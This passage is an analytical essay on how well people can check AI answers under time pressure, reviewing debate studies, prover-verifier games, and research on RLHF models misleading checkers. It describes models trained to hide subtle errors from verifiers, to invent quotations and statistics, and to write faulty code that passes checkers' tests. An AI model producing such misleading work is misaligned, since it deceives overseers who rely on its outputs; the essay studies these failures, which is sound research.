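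Michael and colleagues changed more than the deadline and access to the story, so those two changes may not explain why debate failed in the 2022 studies and succeeded in theirs. Their debates had no fixed length, checkers could interrogate the debaters, and the questions came from a harder selection. They also compared debate with consultancy, whereas the 2022 studies compared arguments plus snippets with snippets alone. Those snippets came from both sides, so a checker without arguments already had evidence for each answer. Consultancy is a much weaker rival, since a dishonest consultant can leave out the passages that would expose him. Khan and colleagues ran something like the older comparison with an AI model as the judge, and it was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments. Among their human checkers, 81% of those who answered a survey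 said they relied mostly on the quotations. The 2022 finding that evidence helps and advocacy doesn't may therefore still hold under the newer method.

Some time pressure remained too. If a debate went on forever, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, which would close the information gap. Michael and colleagues therefore gave checkers a small point penalty for each extra round. The penalty was low enough that a checker who was 90% sure would still gain by continuing if another round made her 92% sure. Even so, in a quarter of the debates that checkers got wrong, they had stopped after a single round. The researchers suspected that judging another round took effort that their scoring had not accounted for. The checkers were paid by the hour, so money cannot explain why they stopped early.

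An information gap has its own weakness as a model of oversight. A judge who cannot see the text has to rely on quotations, and in these experiments she could trust them completely. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The delivery manager is in nearly the opposite position, since she can see the whole program but can't tell what it does. A deadline comes closer to her situation, because the checker can see everything but lacks the time to work through it.

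Neither method creates a capability gap. Khan and colleagues note that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information, while future models may also reason better than their judges. They also tested a gap in ability by having a weaker model judge debates between stronger ones on tasks such as MMLU exam questions, but the debates did not improve its accuracy. In a study by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised lay checkers' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a consultancy did not improve it. Even with a debate, their accuracy was far below the 84% and 88% that checkers reached when they lacked only the text, though the topics and debaters also differed.

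## Checking grade-school maths solutions in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI created a real gap in ability by having a small language model check the maths of a much larger one during training. Afterwards, they showed the large model's solutions to people who could do the maths themselves, giving them 45 seconds for each, to find out whether solutions that a weak model can check are also easier for people to check. If so, developers could train models against a small model, which is far cheaper than asking people.

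The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are single numbers. A program can mark a solution by comparing its final number with the answer key, so the researchers didn't need expert graders.

### A large prover and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues first tried the simplest way to train a model on such problems, which is to reward it only for getting the final number right. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Nothing in the reward discouraged this.

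To keep solutions readable, the researchers adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the prover.

In the first phase of each round, the verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher. In the second, the verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it on a separate set of problems. The prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover is rewarded most for solutions that the verifier scores highly and that are right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it is also prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The researchers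 then add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start the next round. Both models restart from their original weights each time, so the rounds differ only in the verifier's training examples.

The reward depends on how a solution compares with others. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. If a solution ends up 0.8 above the average, its reward depends on the role:

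| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Right or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put giving a right or wrong answer, as the role required, ahead of convincing the verifier, but training went less well. They suspect that the two roles' solutions quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the role without checking any maths. In the first round of the main experiment, a very small model could also learn to tell almost perfectly which role had written a solution, but by the last round it did no better than chance.

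OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes sneaky solutions from different rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. The round 1 solution sets this up correctly but gives 5 times 9 as 36. The round 3 solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, does the remaining arithmetic correctly, and arrives at 75. Anyone who knows their times tables can spot the first mistake, but a checker has to compare the solution with the question to catch the second.

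With each round, the sneaky role needed more training before its wrong solutions convinced the verifier. The researchers also trained separate models only to fool the verifiers. After the initial round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Two of the three kinds of attack could still fool verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

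Checkability requires completeness, which the helpful role is meant to produce, and soundness, which the sneaky role is meant to produce. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, if the prover could be any function, both properties hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome in which the verifier commits first and the prover makes its best response. Real models can't represent every function, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce either property. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that human verifiers may get even a prescribed check wrong.

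The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, but became unstable with one ten times smaller than the smallest of these. The solutions then contained many statements about useful concepts and notation, and one gave the father's age in dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poorly tuned settings as a cause, but they suspect that a judge can be too weak to learn to verify.

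### What 75 people did with 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, about 213 each. They checked solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model at two points in its training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The researchers took up to one right and one wrong solution per problem from each model. They excluded problems with only right or only wrong solutions, which made up about a third of the problems in each round, based on 128 attempts per problem.

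The researchers assigned solutions at random and gave each contractor a balanced mix of right and wrong ones from every model, so guessing would score about 50%. They limited each contractor to four hours of work to reduce practice effects and fatigue. They paid contractors for completing the work and did not tell them whether their verdicts were right. They also excluded four people who did no better than chance. This removed the weakest judges, whereas Bowman and colleagues had removed the strongest, although the verdicts of someone clicking at random can't show how readable a solution is.

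A checker clicked a button when she was ready, and the question and solution appeared together. The instructions told her to judge the whole solution and overlook clumsy language. She could not use scratch paper, a calculator, ChatGPT or the internet. The instructions warned that "you might not have time to read or assess everything" and that "this is by design". They told her to guess from what she had read if time was running out.

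Checkers could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate when checking the correctness-only model's solutions, especially on problems the model did not solve reliably. With the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate over successive rounds, and by the end they did as well as they had with the starting model's.

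Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies without printing the numbers, but rough values can be estimated. OpenAI reports that checkers made "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, and the paper's main chart shows human accuracy on a scale from 65% to 85%. If the comparison is between two points on that chart, checkers were right roughly 81–85% of the time with the starting model and 65–73% with the correctness-only model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the models' own accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. OpenAI says the helpful prover achieved half of the correctness-only model's improvement, so the starting model must have solved about 40% of the problems.

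| Solutions from | Problems the model solved | Checkers' accuracy in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% | Roughly 81–85% |
| Correctness-only model | 80% | Roughly 65–73% |
| Helpful prover, last round | 60% | About the same as for the starting model |

Kirchner and colleagues call the 20-point accuracy gap between the helpful prover and the correctness-only model a "legibility tax", meaning the accuracy given up to keep solutions readable. The size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose when.

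Checkers' results improved over the rounds and ended at the same level as with the starting model, so solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to check than those the model wrote before this training. The "improved legibility" in the paper's title therefore means improvement over the early rounds and the correctness-only model. This is still a useful result, because the model learned to solve 50% more problems with no lasting loss of legibility.

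Problems that a model solves every time are excluded, which complicates comparisons between models. A stronger model leaves a harder set of problems, probably harder for people too. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers kept only problems that passed this filter for every model. If they did not, harder problems may explain some of the checkers' extra errors with the correctness-only model. The helpful prover's result would then be more impressive, because checkers got better even as its remaining problems got harder.

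The instructions asked checkers to judge the whole solution, but the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final number was right. Suppose the correctness-only model writes a page of near-gibberish that ends in the right number. A checker who rejects it has followed her instructions sensibly, but her verdict would count as an error. A manager who relies on checkers to review programs would want her to reject one that was just as unreadable. The paper reports overall accuracy, not the false acceptance rate, so it is unclear how many of the extra errors were rejections of this kind and how many were wrong answers that checkers believed.

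### How much fits into 45 seconds

Brysbaert estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a checker can read about 180 words in 45 seconds, including the question.

The paper reproduces one task as the checkers saw it. In the maths problem, a pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad weigh 50 pounds each. A yellow snake weighs 10 pounds more than the frog, and a red bird 20 pounds less. The problem is to find the total weight of a 20-pound container holding all five animals. The problem has 57 words, and the solution has about 210 if each number counts as a word. Reading both would take an average reader about 67 seconds.

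After 45 seconds, that reader would be about 120 words into the solution, partway through a list of the animals' weights. She would not have reached the final addition or seen whether the solution includes the container's weight. To finish in time, she would have to read about 356 words a minute, faster than most people read a novel. Sums probably take longer to read than prose, especially if she checks them.

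She does not have to read every word, though. Reading the question takes about 14 seconds, which leaves half a minute to add 50, 50, 50, 60, 30 and 20 in her head and look at the last line. The total is 260, and the solution is right. Checkers were told they didn't need to solve the problems themselves, but some may have done so anyway. If everyone had used this shortcut, the way the solutions were written would have made little difference. The large difference between models suggests that many checkers relied on the text.

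The 45-second limit would hardly matter for the problem about Shawna's father. The question has 29 words, and an average reader could read it along with the starting model's solution (about 26 words) in 14 seconds, the round 1 solution (about 97 words) in 32 seconds, or the round 5 solution (about 74 words) in 26 seconds. The solution got shorter between rounds 1 and 5, and checkers also got faster over the rounds. Later solutions may have been easier to check partly because there was less to read, but one example that OpenAI chose cannot show that length explains the change.

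A 45-second limit is harsher for longer solutions, and the correctness-only model's solutions had grown longer. As an invented example, suppose checkers are right 90% of the time when they finish a solution and 50% of the time when they don't. If they finish 80% of the starting model's solutions, they will be right 82% of the time. If they finish only 45% of the correctness-only model's solutions, they will be right 68% of the time. Their error rate nearly doubles, from 18% to 32%, even though the solutions they finish are just as easy to judge as before. The late solutions really were hard to understand, but the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of being too long to finish.

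The reported times do not show how often checkers ran out of time, or whether this happened more often for some models than for others, because Kirchner and colleagues give averages only for correct verdicts. Suppose 40 out of 100 checkers get the right answer in 30 seconds, while the other 60 would need 80 seconds. With a 45-second limit, those 60 have to guess, and half of them guess right. The average time for a correct verdict is then about 36 seconds, although the average checker needed 60. The share of judgments that lasted until the limit would be more useful, but the paper does not report it.

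### The pilot with 60 seconds

Before the main study, the researchers ran a pilot in which ten people had 60 seconds per solution. The pilot's checkers judged sneaky solutions and solutions from a variant of the training that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The main study used different solutions and many more people, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how the time limit affected accuracy. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign the 45-second and 60-second limits for the same solutions.

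The pilot's checkers also saw the rounds in order, over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice may have improved the checkers' performance on later rounds, or that fatigue or boredom may have worsened it. In the main study, they assigned solutions at random and limited each person's hours.

But they did not repeat the test of sneaky solutions. In the pilot, checkers caught a fairly high share of these, though that share fell from round to round. If practice helped checkers more than fatigue hurt them, the real decline was larger than it looked. But fatigue may explain the whole decline if its effect was stronger. The paper's abstract lists the decline among its findings without these caveats.

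A test without people gives better evidence that the flaws became subtler. GPT-4 judged the sneaky solutions in small pieces. In later rounds, the worst piece still scored very low but the average score rose, so the mistakes were confined to a smaller part of each solution.

In one example of a late error, Tom and Jerry are buying paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. The error appears about 200 words into the combined question and solution. An average reader would reach it after about 50 seconds, which is within the pilot's time limit but past the main study's.

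The main study did not test whether solutions written to mislead would fool people, which is half of legibility. Its wrong solutions came from models that had no reward for being wrong. Someone who usually notices an unintentional mistake in 45 seconds may still miss one that a model has learned to hide.

### When small models and hurried people agree

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well the results for verifiers carried over to people. As training went on, solutions that the small model could check also became easier for people to check. The main study supports this for the helpful prover. The finding is encouraging for developers because people played no part in the training, which could easily have filled the solutions with phrases that the small model scored highly but that meant nothing to a person.

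The small verifier model and the people were weak in different ways. The verifier had no deadline but was much less capable than the prover. The people could do grade-school maths, and some could probably have solved every problem on the list, but they might not have had time to finish reading a solution in 45 seconds. Solutions that state each step plainly may help both. The study therefore shows that training against a less able model can help competent people in a hurry. It does not test whether the training would help someone who doesn't understand the subject, such as the delivery manager with her program.

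The agreement is also between two trends over a few rounds: the verifiers became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. Both trends could occur even if the verifier and the people never accepted the same wrong solution. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from a single round and check whether people accept those with high verifier scores more often than those with low ones.

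Even agreement on individual answers is easy to overrate. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of three AI models with those of 19 undergraduates on 20 correct and 20 wrong answers to competition maths problems. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When the models and the students saw an explanation with each answer, kappa was 0.50, which is usually considered moderate agreement.

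But judges who are usually right will often agree simply because they are right. In this comparison, the models were right 85% of the time and the students 81%. If their mistakes were unrelated, and each judge were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, they would still give the same verdict on about 71% of the answers, for a kappa of about 0.43. When they judged answers without explanations and the models could reason first, Zhu and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.48, and unrelated mistakes would have given about 0.47. Most of the agreement therefore comes from being right on the same answers, and the figures provide little evidence that models and people misjudge the same ones.

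In the pilot, the researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers became harder to fool in some tests, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. The pilot was small and flawed, so it may have missed a real improvement. Still, a developer who wants people to be able to check a model's work has to test whether people can.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

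Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax. In their experiment, the same text served as the prover's working and its explanation, so training it to be clear may have interfered with solving the problem. They suggested training one model to get the answer right and another to turn the first model's working into a readable solution. They also worried that training a model's working directly might lead the model to hide its intentions.

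Kim and Lee tried this separation in 2026. They first trained a solver only to get the right answers, then kept it fixed and trained a second model, called a translator, to rewrite its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and gets a higher reward when the verifier recognises a correct answer as correct. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to write a convincing case for a different one. The verifier learns from both roles, as in the original game.

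The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the faithful translator's versions got 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. When Kim and Lee reran the original method, in which one model does both jobs, that model got only 22.3% right.

That gap probably exaggerates the benefit. The original prover had reached about 60%, just 20 points below the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee used much smaller models and changed several details of the training. Their single model also could not work a problem out before writing its solution, which they acknowledge may also have contributed to the legibility tax. Their verifier was closer in size to the models it checked, with about a fifth as many parameters.

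No people took part, so it is still unknown whether the rewritten solutions are easier for a person to check. Kim and Lee say that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but their example shows how a shorter solution can be harder to check. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. In round 8, the faithful translator lists yesterday's 42 books, calculates 126 for today, and answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version is almost the same but answers 126.

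A checker who reads both versions quickly might well prefer the wrong one, because its answer matches the last calculation on the page. To reject it, she has to remember that the question asked for the total for both days. The first version of the faithful translation was wordy but included the final sum. The problem is short enough that she could read either version in 45 seconds. On a harder problem, a solution that skips steps may be quick to read but take longer to check.

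Zhu and colleagues give another reason to test rewritten solutions on people. In their experiments, changing only the style of an explanation did not help AI raters catch wrong answers. For maths, a rewrite helped when it drew on several attempts at the same problem and showed where they disagreed. Kim and Lee's translator works from a single attempt, so if the solver makes a mistake, the translator has no other attempt to compare it with.

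## Checking answers and programs in 3 to 10 minutes after training on human approval

Kirchner and colleagues used people only to test their models after training. Developers often involve people during training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

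Training a model on human approval can reward answers that only look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could still judge a model's outputs after this training. Checkers had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

### Stories and programs from before and after training

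For the reading task, Wen and colleagues took questions from QuALITY and cut the options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A small language model chose one and wrote an argument for it. A checker saw the question, the argument and the whole story, then decided which answer was right. The researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a practice round. They especially wanted to drop anyone who agreed with whatever the model wrote.

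The programming task used APPS, a collection of problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The checkers were ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, who could write their own tests and run the program on them.

Each task had 250 questions. Checkers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and no checker saw the same question twice. Checkers gave their confidence in steps of 25%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

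The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from the verdicts of people in Khan and colleagues' debate research, who had no time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two models. The programming model needed no reward model because it was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This resembled the students' own checking, since in a pilot they had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

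| Training reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False acceptance rate before | False acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: earlier readers' verdicts | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories: Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fairer. The two starting rates for stories differ by almost six points even though the starting model was the same, so small differences in the table mean little. But the increases are large. Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the readers, depending on the reward, and for 90% of the students, so a few easily misled people do not account for the increases.

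The checkers' approval rate also rose after training, by 6.0 and 9.4 points for stories and 14.3 points for programs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the same questions. Those models did become more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. If the same time limits applied, the deadline cannot explain that difference.

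### Worse than a coin toss

After the model had trained on earlier readers' verdicts, checkers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

Lack of time alone cannot produce this result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), puts the reading model's accuracy at about 52% before the Chatbot Arena training and 50% after it. Training with the other reward barely changed accuracy either. When half the answers are right, a checker who accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses will be wrong half the time. A deadline can therefore move her error rate towards 50%, but an error rate above 50% must have another cause.

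Checkers were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they must have accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. Before training, they had accepted right answers about 14 points more often than wrong ones. The model's arguments must have misled people, because the arguments are what changed. The researchers had chosen wrong options that tempt people, but those options were just as tempting before training, when checkers still did better than chance. Perhaps a fluent argument helps most when the answer already sounds plausible.

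The scoring rule complicates this a little, because it counted being unsure about a right answer as an error, but not being unsure about a wrong one. This inflates the error rate only if people were unsure more often about right answers than about wrong ones, which would also suggest that the wrong ones were more convincing. With 250 verdicts, chance typically moves an error rate by three or four points, so 58.5% is probably not a fluke, but it is a single result. The Chatbot Arena reward led to an error rate of 48.2%, about what guessing would give.

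A coin toss is the wrong comparison for programs, because most of them were faulty. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%, which they describe as similar to the original figure. A student who rejected every program without reading it would therefore have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students did slightly better than that before training and clearly worse after it. (Someone who needs a working program can't reject everything, of course.)

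Checkers' comments help explain what the training changed. One question was about what redirecting funds would do in relation to open-access journals. The starting model gave a loose, general argument for the wrong answer. The trained model defended the same wrong answer with apparent quotations full of invented statistics, and the checker cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The starting model also tended to contradict itself, for instance by defending one answer and then choosing the other. The trained model did this less, so checkers had fewer easy clues that an answer was wrong.

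In the programming task, the starting model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a student checker wrote, while the trained model's faulty programs could pass every test the checker wrote. In one pair of programs, the starting model's version passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, and its structure was clear enough for the checker to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's version passed only 32.6%, but the checker could not follow its logic, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed all three.

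The deadline probably still contributed to the errors on stories. A reader who can't finish the story has to rely on the argument, so a misleading argument does more harm. Parrish and colleagues' checkers had 90 seconds and only the story, and they were right 62% to 70% of the time. Wen and colleagues' checkers had twice as long and also saw an argument, but they were right 57% to 59% of the time even before training. This is weak evidence because the questions and the people differed, but it suggests that some checkers would have done better to ignore the argument and search the story.

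### A limit that readers nearly always reached

Wen and colleagues checked whether people had made less effort with the trained models' outputs and found that they had not. Readers used the full three minutes on average for outputs from both before and after training. Students averaged 540 of their 600 seconds on the starting model's programs and 558 on the trained model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and the tests were more varied.

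The average time equaled the three-minute maximum, so practically every reader ran out of time. At a normal reading speed for fiction, a person reads fewer than 800 words in three minutes, at most a fifth of a typical QuALITY story, and some of that time goes to reading the argument. The researchers cite Parrish and colleagues' two-turn debate study as a precedent for the limit, but that study allowed five minutes.

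The ten-minute limit was tight too. Judgments took 558 seconds on average and none could take longer than 600, so students finished at most 14% of them in the first five minutes. The average doesn't show how many students reached the limit.

The recorded times are less informative when the time limit cuts checking short. If the trained model's arguments took five minutes to check properly and the starting model's took four, a three-minute limit would produce records of three minutes for both. The equal times are good evidence that people tried equally hard, but they don't measure how long each kind of argument takes to check properly.

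The outputs may have become more misleading, or just slower to check, in which case more time would have helped a lot. The researchers could have tested this by giving some checkers half an hour or no time limit, but they didn't. On the stories, checkers did worse than guessing, so slowness can't be the whole explanation. More time would probably still have reduced the errors, since people who read a whole story without a deadline usually agree on the right answer.

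The error rate for the programs does not show whether students would have judged them better with more time. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled logic. A student with an hour might have worked through the logic and found the fault, or might have written a few more simple tests and become more confident in a broken program.

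The study also provides little evidence about less able judges. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their checkers' ability, and suggest testing both less and more capable people. All the readers were native English speakers experienced in this kind of work, and all the students were experienced programmers. Because the study used one level of ability and one time limit per task, it can't show whether a novice with several hours would have accepted the same faulty programs.

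### A model that had seen a tenth of the story

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this study shows how much ordinary RLHF does so. They found that the code gave the model in training fewer than 500 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length, and gave the reward model none of the story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question.

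So the model usually could not determine the right answer, and the reward model could not detect whether the answer it gave was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could then improve its score only by writing better arguments for that answer.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, and the older model or prompt must have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

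The critique also has gaps. It was done on a small computing budget and did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. It also did not retrain the model that produced the worse-than-guessing result, although that model's reward model had the same flaw. The programming model's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

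The original researchers replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text is a realistic stand-in for them. Chandna and colleagues object that the published paper never mentions this choice. They add that the judges in earlier debate studies, who also couldn't see the text, had other help.

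A reader with three minutes can still look up one suspicious quotation, so the reply is wrong to equate having little time with not having the text. The reward model did not have the text and could not look up any quotations, so the model in training was not penalized for inventing them. If the reward had come from people who caught even a few invented quotations, the model might have learned to be more careful.

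The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training has this effect, but it casts less doubt on the measurements of people. The checkers had the whole story and still accepted most of the wrong answers. The model had been given little of the story, but training had made its arguments sound as if they drew on all of it. Such arguments may be unusually easy to expose with more time, because a search of the story will show that an invented quotation isn't there. A stronger model given the whole story could support a wrong answer with real passages, and an extra ten minutes might then help checkers much less.

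### How long paid raters get

If people paid to rate AI answers also get about three minutes, they may have similarly high false acceptance rates. Wen and colleagues suggest that the anonymous users who supply much of the public feedback on models may spend only about a minute, but they give no data for this.

Few figures exist for paid raters, and the closest match is from 2023. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg report, based partly on internal documents, which found that Google's contractors had deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, the guidelines told workers to grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and said that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. One training example concerned doses of a blood-pressure drug.

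More recent accounts confirm that raters work under time limits, but the limits they give are for larger tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, describes an on-screen timer at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Workers who exceed the limit can give up the task or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they get nothing if they don't finish within the extra time. One language specialist there said that most one-hour tasks are too hard to finish in an hour. A former AI trainer writing for The Spinoff in October 2025 recalled having up to three hours at first for some tasks. That time included finding an image, thinking up several questions about it and writing ideal answers, so the limit is little guide to how long raters spend deciding whether one answer is right.

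Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes work that included reviewing AI output, with software that passed a task to someone else when time ran out, but does not say how many minutes workers had. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that managers told a team of raters working on Google's products to expect heavier workloads, but does not say how long each task takes. A three-minute limit has a precedent in paid work, but these accounts do not show how common it is now, and none gives a limit for checking a program.

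Real raters may also have less reason to be careful than the readers in the experiment, who earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes each. According to Fraizer, generalist raters on Google's products start at $16 an hour, and one British Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch that he started at $15. A rater whose pay drops when the timer runs out also has a reason to stop checking early. If pay and penalties matter as much as they seemed to in Parrish and colleagues' pilot, real raters with a three-minute limit might accept more wrong answers than these readers did.

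Some raters lack knowledge as well as time. Google's contractors had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, according to the Bloomberg report. Under instructions quoted by Android Authority, reviewers of Google's Gemini model were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or maths, a rule that works only if reviewers recognise what they don't know.

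## Comparing solution formats when checkers may take as long as they like

Many experiments let checkers study an explanation for as long as they like or accept it after a glance. Researchers then record the time taken as a result, alongside accuracy, instead of fixing it in advance with a deadline. This shows how much checking people choose to do, which a deadline would hide. But accuracy is harder to interpret without a deadline, because people who stop early might have done better if they had carried on.

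### Four versions of the same solution

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check maths solutions better when the solutions are not long blocks of text. It used grade-school word problems like those in the 45-second study, with solutions of four to seven steps, and had an AI model present each solution in four formats. Plain steps were ordinary text. Interactive steps appeared one at a time, with a colour for each quantity. The code-like format wrote the solution as simplified program code and tracked the value of each variable. The graph showed quantities as boxes, joined by lines for the calculations. All the formats except plain steps were interactive and also had a panel with the question and a summary of its key numbers.

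The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and randomly assigned each to one format. Every student checked ten solutions with no time limit and named the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. The researchers excluded four students who had averaged under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds per solution, suspecting that these students had guessed or become distracted.

| Format | Accuracy | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
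|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format was significantly better than plain steps for both accuracy and finding the faulty step. The differences in accuracy among the interactive formats could be due to chance, as could all the differences in time. Students' times had standard deviations of around 40 seconds. If those figures describe differences between students, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about ten seconds between two formats, and the largest gap was seven seconds.

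The paper also seems to contain a copying mistake. Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall differences in accuracy, error location and time. The H statistic measures how far the groups differ when all the students are ranked together, and three different measurements would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The tests between pairs of formats have their own statistics and support the findings on accuracy and error location. They show no significant difference in time, so the abstract's claim that interactive formats led to faster responses is too strong.

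A bigger problem with the accuracy figures is that nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues wanted each student to see one example of each of nine types of error, such as a missing step or a mix-up of units. They acknowledge the imbalance, but worried that the 18 solutions needed for a balanced set would tire students.

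Even so, the graph seems to have reduced false acceptances. With plain steps, students judged an average of 7.35 of the ten solutions correctly. Only one solution was correct, so on average they caught between 6.35 and 7.35 of the nine wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 18% to 29%. The same calculation for the graph gives 5% to 16%.

A format could lower the rate just by making students suspicious of everything, and one correct solution per student is too few to rule this out. But suspicion alone would not help a student name the faulty step, and a guess would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The error-location figures are therefore the study's best evidence that the interactive formats helped.

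Without a deadline, undergraduates took about a minute to check a solution to a grade-school problem, so many of them would probably not have finished within the 45-second limit. This comparison is rough because these students also had to work out which step was wrong and type it in.

### Highlights that made people quicker to accept

The use of colour in these formats came partly from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), in which models highlight the facts they use. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes its answer with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts, and the screen shows the text in each pair of tags in the same colour.

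For their human study, the researchers took 60 right and 60 wrong highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, then removed the highlighting to make a plain version of each. Because the two versions had the same wording, this comparison is cleaner than one between plain text and a graph. The 63 student checkers judged ten answers each and saw only one of the two versions.

| | Highlighted | Plain |
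|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Accuracy on right answers | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.83% | 72.21% |

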